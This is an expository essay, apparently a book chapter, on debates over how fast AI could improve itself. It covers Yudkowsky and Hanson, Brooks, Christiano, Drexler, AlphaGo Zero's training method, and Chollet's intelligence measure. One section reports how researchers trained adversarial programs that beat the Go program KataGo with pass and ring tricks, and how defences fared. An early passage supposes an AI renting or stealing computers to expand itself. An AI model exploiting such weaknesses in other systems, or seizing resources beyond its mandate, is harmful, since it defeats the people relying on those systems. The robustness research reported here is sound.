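Yudkowsky's 2013 paper states the problem more carefully, using the analogy of an atomic pile, as Turing had. In a pile, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, *k* would be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. The numbers in the last column below are invented.

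| Value of *k* | Yudkowsky's name for the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fizzle | At *k* = 0.5, one unit leads to ½, then ¼, and so on. The total never exceeds 2. |
| Slightly above 1 | Combustion | At *k* = 1.01, each round's gain doubles about every 70 rounds. |
| Well above 1 | Explosion | At *k* = 2, each round's gain is twice the last. |

The case for a fizzle is that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each further step of progress. Suppose the gain from work is the base-10 logarithm of the amount of work. Then 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 3. Reinvesting that gain raises the work to 1,003 units, which bring a gain of about 3.001, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing.

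The length of a round matters as much as *k*. In the first man-made chain reaction, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was slow because a small share of the neutrons came out late, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI system that had to wait for new chip factories would also grow slowly. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could rewrite its software, or rent or steal more computers, and so begin the next round almost at once. He contrasted the brain, which grew about fivefold in five million years, with an AI that might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

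Nobody knew the value of *k*, and Yudkowsky said he could make only qualitative predictions. A reader replied that he therefore could not claim the rise would take a day rather than six months. Yudkowsky answered that people could comfortably follow only a narrow range of the possible speeds, so the process would probably be much slower or much faster. He therefore expected a self-improving system either to get stuck, as EURISKO had, or to break through.

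Another reader questioned what such a program would rewrite. He expected a real AI to have a fairly small program, which people would already have made efficient, and a vast number of learned connections. The AI might understand those connections no better than people understand their neurons. This describes modern neural networks well. As he said, such a system could still design a better successor, but the successor would have to be trained, which takes time.

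Yudkowsky also expected a jump once a program could do AI theory as researchers do, for instance by rewriting the standard textbook. One objection was that this would require so much ability that people might have years of warning.

His position rules out many years in which the best AI systems contribute to their own improvement while progress neither stalls nor speeds up sharply. If that happened, the range between stalled and explosive progress would be much wider than he thought. One slow project would not refute him, because he expected a faster one to overtake it.

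### Hanson's reply

Hanson held that a capable mind consists mainly of content, meaning many separately acquired facts, skills and special methods. A better overall design helps, but a builder who has one must still acquire the content. Many firms and laboratories would each produce some of it, then sell it or copy what others had produced. Ability would grow gradually, so no single builder would get far ahead.

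The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described intelligence similarly in 2019, as a "conglomerate of a bunch of different heuristics that are all task specific". In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote him and reply that a machine that mastered all those heuristics would still be dangerous. They are right that Hanson's view is about how quickly machines become capable and does not imply that capable machines are safe.

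Hanson also expected rapid change. He had modelled an economy in which people could scan human brains and run copies of them on computers, and concluded that it might double in size every few months. Yudkowsky objected that this scenario added minds without improving them. He thought four chimpanzees could not do the work of one person, and that larger, faster or better-designed minds would matter more than extra copies. Hanson replied that he had left those factors out to keep the model workable, not because he thought them negligible.

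Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about how much AI would change the world than about where the change would come from. A small team moving far ahead in many fields at once would be evidence against Hanson, as would a system that gained broad ability from very little acquired content. Yudkowsky later argued that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, was evidence for his side, and Hanson disagreed.

### Brooks on performance and competence

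Rodney Brooks thought that people were frightened because they misjudged the machines they already had. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), he traced the mistake to our habit of estimating competence from one performance, which works well with people. If a stranger in a foreign city gives sensible directions, it is reasonable to ask the same person how to pay for the bus. If a shop assistant sends a customer looking for electrical fittings to the garden tools, the customer will ask somebody else next time. Brooks uses "competence" to mean ability across a range of related tasks. This is a little different from intelligence, because an expert can be competent without being a fast learner.

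The habit of inferring competence from performance fails with machines because their abilities do not go together the way a person's do. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) gives the example of the chess programs that followed Deep Blue. These programs played better than any person but did not know that they were playing a game. They could not explain why a type of move was good, and they could teach beginners only by playing against them.

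His other example was a program that correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. It could not locate the baby exactly, and it had no model of how eyes and feet fit together on a body. Brooks thought it could give the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts. Two years later he made the same point with a photograph of people playing Frisbee. A person who recognised the scene would also know that a Frisbee is round, that nobody can eat one and that a three-month-old baby can't play.

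Machines have since passed several of the limits he named.

| What Brooks said machines could not do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Say which part of a picture the baby occupies | Passed. Programs now routinely outline separate objects in a picture. |
| Answer everyday questions about a photograph | Passed. Models that take both images and text do this, though they still make mistakes. |
| Understand a one-page program as well as a student after a month of classes | Passed. Language models write and correct much longer programs. |
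| Explain a chess move to a person | Partly passed. Language models can discuss moves, but the strongest chess engines do not explain their own. |
| Adapt to a small change in the rules of a game | Partly passed. Stockfish plays Fischer Random Chess, but only because its developers prepared it to. |
| Guide a robot to pick up a baby, feed it and change it | Not passed. |

Brooks wrote that nobody knew how hard these limits would be to overcome. He expected progress to be slow, but on images and code it was much faster than he expected. In a later essay, *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that language models cannot reason at all. They now solve mathematical and programming problems that people solve by reasoning, so his claim holds only if reasoning must be done the way people do it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that Brooks still did not expect coding jobs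 to disappear soon or AI programs to replace scientists soon.

The general warning holds even though particular examples have failed, because a machine that passes one of these tests may still fail a similar one that any person would pass. Brooks added that people often do part of the machine's work without noticing. A search engine offers several results and the user picks the right one, much as Lenat picked out EURISKO's better ideas each morning. The warning would no longer hold if a machine's success at one task predicted its success at related tasks as reliably as a person's does.

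This argument does not refute Yudkowsky, though. He thought existing programs lacked the important part, and he did not infer from Deep Blue that general intelligence was near. According to the sudden-discovery argument, the decisive system would look unimpressive for most of its development.

Brooks's warning about exponential trends has the same problem, because Yudkowsky had taken care not to rely on continued growth in computing power. The iPod does give a good reason to distrust smooth curves. Between 2003 and 2007, the storage on an iPod costing about $400 doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. At that rate it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Buyers had stopped asking for more once their music fitted.

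Brooks's more relevant objection was that superintelligent machines could not take people by surprise, because less capable and merely annoying ones would come first, and people would adapt. Yet he also wrote that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was developed for thirty years before a success that no one predicted, and that other neglected ideas might also produce sudden steps. Such steps need not lead to superintelligence, but the possibility of them makes surprise harder to rule out.

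He also denied that a machine could be powerful enough to outwit society and still fail to understand the harm it was doing, so he thought the imaginary machine that turns everything into paper clips was impossible. He accepted only milder cases, such as advertising software that keeps offering flights to someone who has just bought a ticket. Here he seems to make the mistake he warned against. A person clever enough to defeat every human opponent would understand what people want, but a machine may have the first ability without the second. A system that carried out long, complicated work and still followed its instructions in an obviously unwanted way would be evidence against him.

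### Christiano's weaker version

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued the point about earlier, weaker machines more carefully in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that doing something slightly worse is usually easier than doing it well, so somebody would probably build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI system before anyone built the powerful one. The weaker version would already be valuable, so people would use it and invest in it, and the world would change a great deal before the stronger version arrived.

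In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with a few per cent in recent decades, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

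"Slow" is a confusing name for this. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come further in the future. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual progress to the side of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but is a bad place to ski. It describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human work, by economic value, to all of it, and clearly superhuman systems follow within another year. Wiener's worry about people reacting too late also applies to a three-year transition.

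Christiano's prediction would be refuted if world output doubled in one year without first having doubled over four, but by then the answer would be of little use. An earlier sign would be a system that did very valuable work when the best version before it had been nearly worthless. Yudkowsky's side expected such a jump because they thought weak AI might be far less useful than Christiano supposed.

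People who disagree in this way may agree about everything they can observe. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract chains of premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about whether AI threatens human survival differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom disagreed about the present state of the technology.

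### How often other technologies jumped

History offers some indirect evidence. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which a technology improved far faster than its past record suggested. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a machine's record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 has made 200 units of progress, or 100 years' worth, in five years, so AI Impacts would count a jump of 95 years.

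The group examined 38 trends. It called a jump large if it covered at least 100 years of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it. Twenty trends had a jump of at least ten years, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large and robust jumps.

These figures exaggerate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed to have had them. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count on LessWrong, found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies.

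The result also depends on which curve a researcher expects to continue. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. If their growth was itself accelerating, as the naval data suggest, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, and some of them show a gap in Christiano's argument. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, and weaker versions did come first, but they could not set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. A gradual increase in range had caused a sudden jump in the record, because the crossing required a minimum range. Anyone who had followed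 the speed and range of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming. Whether a similar jump in AI could be foreseen depends on whether anyone is measuring the ability that has to reach the minimum.

Nuclear weapons come closest to what Yudkowsky feared. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace's list of possible causes includes newly discovered physics, a chain reaction with a threshold, and huge investment (about $23 billion in 2018 dollars). The case supports the idea that a new principle can produce a jump, but not the premise that a small group could do it cheaply.

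High-temperature superconductors fit that premise better. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance, at more than about 30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. In 1986 a ceramic unexpectedly reached that limit, and the following year a related material passed 90 degrees above absolute zero, 140 years ahead of the trend. These discoveries did not come from a programme on the scale of the nuclear one.

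Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that tracked something close to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. People work steadily on what they most want, which leaves fewer easy gains for a newcomer to find. Six trends are too few to prove this, but the pattern is what Christiano would expect if AI developers already compete to make their systems useful.

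The two cases from AI also favour gradual progress. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs on one Swedish list never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. The error rate in image recognition didn't either when AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous, won a leading competition in 2012, although that comparison had only two earlier years of data. Each measure covers a single task, so they provide little evidence about general intelligence. A clear jump of a century's worth of progress or more on a broad measure of AI ability would be strong evidence that AI does not follow the usual pattern.

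Yudkowsky had already questioned forecasting AI by historical comparison. Hanson compared AI with the spread of farming, the futurist Ray Kurzweil compared it with the steady improvement of computer chips, and one critic compared it with failed prophecies of a new world. Each comparison gave a different forecast. The past frequency of jumps is a reasonable starting point, but it cannot settle whether a technology that helps to improve itself is comparable to earlier ones.

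### Drexler's services

These arguments all left open whether a powerful AI system would be a single thing. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that it need not be. He observed that AI development produces systems that perform tasks, such as translation. He expected developers to keep adding such services until together they could do nearly everything, including developing new services. The collection would be generally intelligent, but no part of it would have to be an agent with broad goals of its own.

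Drexler accepted that AI could speed up AI research and that this could lead to an intelligence explosion. But he expected the improvement to happen across many tools and laboratories, as it does now, with people choosing the goals. A program that rewrote itself in secret would have no special advantage, because the same techniques would speed up ordinary research first. By the time anyone could build such a program, the rest of the world would already have very powerful AI services.

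On Drexler's account, people could keep setting the objectives while capability rose extremely fast. He also distinguished learning from competence, much as Good had distinguished latent intelligence from present skill.

He argued that developers would have little reason to build a dangerous agent, since customers want particular tasks done. But he did not claim that services would be safe. They could help people with bad intentions, make products more addictive, or make it easier for somebody to build such an agent.

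Drexler's forecast would be wrong if broad agents proved more useful than collections of narrower tools, and developers competed to sell them. Part of this has happened. One language model can now translate, write code and answer questions, and companies sell agents that work through long tasks with little supervision. Drexler had allowed for services with broad knowledge, so a general-purpose model does not by itself refute his forecast. The agents are harder to reconcile with it, because customers are paying for a system that chooses its own steps.

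## 2016 to 2024: programs that taught themselves Go

A result in Go restarted the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player removes a group of the opponent's connected stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go has so many possible positions that for decades the best programs played far worse than professionals.

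One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Both versions first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against themselves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (October 2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

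### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Its input is the position of both players' stones, now and over the previous seven turns, and whose turn it is. It has two outputs. The first, **p**, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second, *v*, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. The network's adjustable numbers start out random, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

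Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the program looks ahead 1,600 times, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each look-ahead follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and its *v* goes into a running average for every move along the line.
2. The program plays a move. The more often the search tried a move, the more likely the program is to play it. The search's shares form a second list of probabilities, **π**.
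3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result, *z*, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training adjusts the network so that **p** moves closer to **π** and *v* moves closer to *z*. The improved network then guides the next search.

The method works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. At each position in a line of play, the search takes the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value found so far for that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The search tries a move early if the network gives it a high probability, but the move's bonus shrinks with every try. If the move keeps leading to bad positions, the search switches to others.

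The training step reduces this loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The third adds up the squares of all the network's adjustable numbers, *θ*, and multiplies the sum by a small constant, *c* = 0.0001. This discourages extreme values, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

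Here is an example with invented numbers and only three possible moves.

| Move | Network's probability | Times the search tried it | Search's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 400 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,120 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 80 | 0.05 |

If the network gave *v* = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is −(0.25 log 0.60 + 0.70 log 0.30 + 0.05 log 0.10), or about 1.09 with natural logarithms. Its minimum here would be 0.75, if the network's probabilities matched the search's. Training therefore moves probability from A to B and raises *v*.

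Samuel's checkers program had also learned from look-ahead, but he had to supply its features and fix the value of the pieces by hand. AlphaGo Zero's network formed its own features and learned from the results of finished games to evaluate positions by the chance of winning. DeepMind also used a test much like Samuel's contest between Alpha and Beta. A new network was used to generate self-play games only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the current best one.

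### The results

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random play.

| | First run | Second run, with a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Opponent in the final match | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online |
| Score | 100–0 | 89–11 |

AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months and ran on 48 of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks. AlphaGo Zero used four.

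After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. It found several corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

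Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted 54 per cent of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49 per cent for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating the imitator within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero's makers could not have given it the new corner sequences, because nobody knew them. This is clear evidence against the strong reading of Samuel's slogan, that a machine produces only what its makers already knew.

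AlphaGo Zero did not learn anything besides Go. That fits the dependence argument, but it is weak evidence, because the network could output only a Go move and an estimate of who was winning, and so had no way to show any other ability.

### What people still supplied

AlphaZero removed several features that were specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, so AlphaGo Zero could get eight training positions from every one it played. This isn't true of chess, so AlphaZero didn't use these symmetries in any game. DeepMind had also tuned AlphaGo Zero's search for Go, but AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, except that the amount of random exploration depended on the usual number of legal moves.

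*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero won 28 chess games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not exploit the symmetries of the Go board, so doing so was not essential.

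Both programs still used the rules of the game to look ahead. MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learned a substitute for the rules. Its network turns the position into internal numbers, then predicts how a move will change them, which moves to choose next and how the game will turn out. The numbers need not correspond to a real board, as long as they lead to good plans. MuZero remained superhuman at the three board games and set records on Atari video games, for which nobody had supplied rules.

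| What people supplied | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hand-made features of positions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rules for looking ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A working game to practise in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What counts as winning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The design of the network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
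| The search method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which treated cognition as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. AlphaGo Zero had the rules, the layout of the board and its symmetries. Its programmers had also built in tree search and convolution, a network design that detects the same small patterns anywhere on the board.

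Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari player, which had no built-in rules, tree search or special treatment of any game. He suspected that DeepMind had tried that system on Go, failed and not reported it. He had no direct evidence, but he reasonably inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its built-in structure. DeepMind's own tests support him on the network design. When the team changed only the design and kept the same training games, one improvement added more than 600 Elo points and another added about 600 more.

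Marcus also wrote that he would be astonished if a version without convolution, or something equivalent, did as well with similar training. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players when it used a great deal of search. But it trained more slowly than a convolutional program and played worse with the same computing power, as Marcus would have expected.

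His comparison with people is the most relevant to intelligence. A person who knows Go can play on a board of another size without relearning the game, or say where to play to lose territory on purpose, but AlphaGo Zero could do neither.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, described another limit in ASU Now's *AI taught itself to beat us at our own game* (2017). AlphaGo Zero could play as many games as needed in a perfect simulator, since the rules of Go determine exactly what each move does. Few real tasks can be simulated this well. A program that learned medicine by self-play, for example, would need simulated patients that responded just as real ones do. People have to learn from far fewer examples, and Kambhampati thought they do so by drawing on knowledge from the rest of their lives.

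He also thought it far-fetched that AI could threaten humanity, and compared narrow systems to calculators and cranes. His point about simulators does not support that conclusion. The lack of good simulators limits what self-play can safely achieve, but people can still use poor ones. Wiener's machine for launching weapons is dangerous because it has learned in a simulator that differs from real war.

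### How fast AlphaGo Zero passed human players

Byrnes used AlphaZero to argue that a self-learning system would need much work to match a skilled person but little more to far surpass one. A reader of his essay checked this claim against the training curve for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. The reader estimated that the program reached about 2,400 Elo points after 15 hours, roughly level with the thousandth-best human player, and about 4,000 after 40 hours, somewhat better than the best human player.

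These readings fit well with the paper's report that AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, after 36 hours. A straight line between the reader's two points gives 3,744 at that hour. The human equivalents are less certain. If Lee Sedol's 4–1 defeat reflects the true difference in strength, he was about 240 points below AlphaGo Lee, at around 3,500, a level AlphaGo Zero would have reached after about 32 hours. But five games are a very small sample.

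By these figures, the program needed 15 hours to go from random moves to the level of the thousandth-best player, and another 25 to pass the best. Most of the computing therefore came after it had reached a skilled human level, so Byrnes's description does not fit if "work" means computing. It fits better if "work" means research, because DeepMind's researchers did not intervene once training had started.

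The reader then estimated how much more computing each gain required. Training for 40 hours instead of 15 takes about 2.7 times as much computing. Assuming between 100,000 and a million Go players, the reader put the gain at 1.9 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the players' abilities are spread). That implies more than four standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computing. Progress within a single run can look too fast, partly because training usually makes smaller adjustments towards the end. In this run, however, the adjustments were first reduced after 400,000 of the 700,000 steps. If the steps were evenly spaced, that was at about hour 41, just after the period measured.

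The reader cautiously assumed that each tenfold increase in computing adds two to four standard deviations of skill. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5. Closing that gap of 5.5 would take about 24 to 560 times as much computing (10^(5.5/4) to 10^(5.5/2)), though the reader gave a range of 30 to 300. A developer who already had a large data centre could quickly manage the lower figure, but not one who had used all the available chips to reach a skilled human level.

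DeepMind achieved AlphaZero's even shorter times by using many chips at once. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, during which 5,000 TPUs generated games that would have taken a single TPU more than two years.

The crossing was much slower when measured in years of research. Programs with tree search and hand-made features had reached a strong amateur level by about 2007, nine years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. NeuroGo, an early program that learned Go mainly by self-play, dates from 1996, and Silver and colleagues rated it and a successor as weak amateurs. Self-play stayed unimpressive for two decades and then beat every other approach. This largely fits the sudden-discovery argument, but the success of self-play did not surprise people, because programs trained on human games had already beaten the best players.

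### Two lessons from one program

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the result as evidence for his side ("foom" is slang for a sudden, explosive rise in an AI system's ability). AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries and played better without it, whereas Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than a better design. A single laboratory had built the program from a simple design, although Hanson had expected many companies to supply the parts of a capable system. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any program improving its own design. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains".

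Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world in which self-play is possible. Hanson's side could now argue that the real world contains facts that even a very fast learner would find hard to acquire. Yudkowsky asked them to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that he had never denied the power of simple general tools. Computer science already had several that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most useful software is a complicated combination of such tools, and in his view the details of the combination matter more than any single part. His question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across as many tasks as the economy contains, and he thought a single program built mainly from one tool provided little evidence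 about that.

One of his readers suggested that stronger evidence would be AI systems that kept becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complicated. Another replied that AlphaGo Zero was already part of such a pattern, since similar networks had succeeded at recognising images and playing Atari games.

Yudkowsky was right that human knowledge of Go was replaceable. But the program still relied on acquired knowledge, which it produced by playing 4.9 million games against itself. It could do this only because it had a perfect simulator, so its success does little to undermine Hanson's view of broader abilities.

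Later events also complicated the point about a single laboratory. Other groups soon built superhuman Go programs, including KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019. After the equivalent of 513 days of training on one V100 graphics processor, KataGo could beat two of the strongest rival programs. DeepMind's lead therefore did not last, which is what Hanson would have expected. But KataGo also shows that a small project can reproduce a result with far less computing power once people know the method works, and the sudden-discovery argument depends on something similar.

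In a later dialogue, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether Yudkowsky's early writing had relied too much on the abstract idea of a program improving itself. Ngo thought such ideas become messier in practice. Yudkowsky said that events like AlphaZero had changed his views a lot, but that Christiano's arguments for gradual progress had not.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

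All this evidence concerns how well the programs play on average. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for the worst case by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary learned much as AlphaGo Zero had, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when it looked ahead. It could run that network on any position but could not see its internal numbers. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo and learned little, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

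The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not look ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified version, so the researchers trained another.

The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. The table shows how often this adversary beat the unmodified KataGo.

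| KataGo's look-aheads per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 look-aheads per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million look-aheads take more than an hour, even on an expensive home computer.

KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but the adversary is not good at Go, and amateurs beat it easily. In a typical loss to the adversary, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game. Often it fell sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

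People can use the trick too. One member of the team studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have since used similar attacks against several Go programs. Wang and colleagues described their player as an expert, so his results do not show that an average amateur could do the same. Amateurs can easily avoid the trap, though, and Tseng and colleagues noted that the defence is easy to explain to a novice.

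KataGo's developer suggested that its network uses a local rule to assess whether a group is safe, which works for ordinary groups but fails when the stones form a large ring. A person who understands why groups survive can follow the ring and count its remaining empty points. If this is right, KataGo plays far better than any human without having fully learned one of the first ideas beginners learn.

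KataGo's network does not change between games, and its weakness persisted even after its developer retrained it. A human champion who lost one game this way would see what had happened and avoid it in the next. A defender of KataGo could reply that any fixed player has weaknesses, and that a human champion would look foolish too if an opponent could practise against a frozen copy of them for millions of games. The flaw was also not easy to find, since training the adversary took 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo had used.

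Enthusiasts and professionals had practiced against KataGo and used it for analysis for about three years, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the flaw before. This is evidence that high performance can make a fault harder to find, the condition for a distinct danger that Wiener's weapons example left open. KataGo's users had little reason to check its evaluation of a position against their own. But the case falls short of a distinct danger because opponents set out to cause the failure. In a system that mattered more, such attacks would count as deliberate misuse.

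### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it then won 47 per cent of games against a KataGo that looked ahead 4,096 times. The adversary still used a ring, but in a slightly different way.

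Tseng and colleagues then tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other was the transformer program, which they built to test whether convolution caused the local rule. For each defence, they trained a new adversary against the finished program. The table shows the results when the defending program looked ahead 65,536 times per move.

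| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A transformer instead of convolution | 78% |

All three of these adversaries used rings. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to defend against one often failed against the next.

The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary beat the program from the nine rounds in 81 per cent of games when the program looked ahead 512 times, but in only 4 per cent when it looked ahead 4,096 times. Defending against any single known attack also took little computing power, so training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. These figures are for programs from 2023 and 2024, and later versions of KataGo may do better.

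One adversary exploited a weakness that did not involve a ring, and beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91 per cent of games at 512 look-aheads. KataGo would give away two stones and then need to take one back, which the rule against repeating a position forbade. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

Because the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play itself. A program that plays only copies of itself meets opponents with the same blind spot, so they rarely exploit it. A general understanding of when groups survive would have helped KataGo win, but it learned a rule that was good enough against its copies. This is evidence on whether a system pursuing a narrow objective might discover something much more general on the way, the point on which the sudden-discovery and dependence arguments directly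 conflict. KataGo did not find the general idea even within Go. Training against a varied population of opponents might have produced it, but people would have had to set that up.

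## 2019 to 2026: tests meant to separate intelligence from skill

KataGo could beat any professional and still fall for a trick that novices can learn to avoid, so a record of wins is a poor guide to what a program has understood. Chollet (2019) had already proposed a different measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He complained that AI researchers compared machines with people by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games and video games, even though developers can raise that skill without making the system better at learning anything else. They can build in knowledge of the task, as Samuel did with his checkers features, or supply almost unlimited practice, as DeepMind did when AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games.

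People overlook this because, as Brooks had observed, a person's skill at one task is good evidence of wider ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it, but a chess program may have become strong in another way. Some AI researchers had complained that critics stop calling an achievement intelligent once a machine manages it. Chollet answered that these researchers were confusing intelligence, which is a process, with its product. The people who wrote the chess program used their intelligence to produce it.

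### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet went further than Brooks and tried to turn the distinction into a quantity. He defined a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for what the system already knew, how much practice it had and how far the test differed from the practice. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × *D* / (*P* + *E*)

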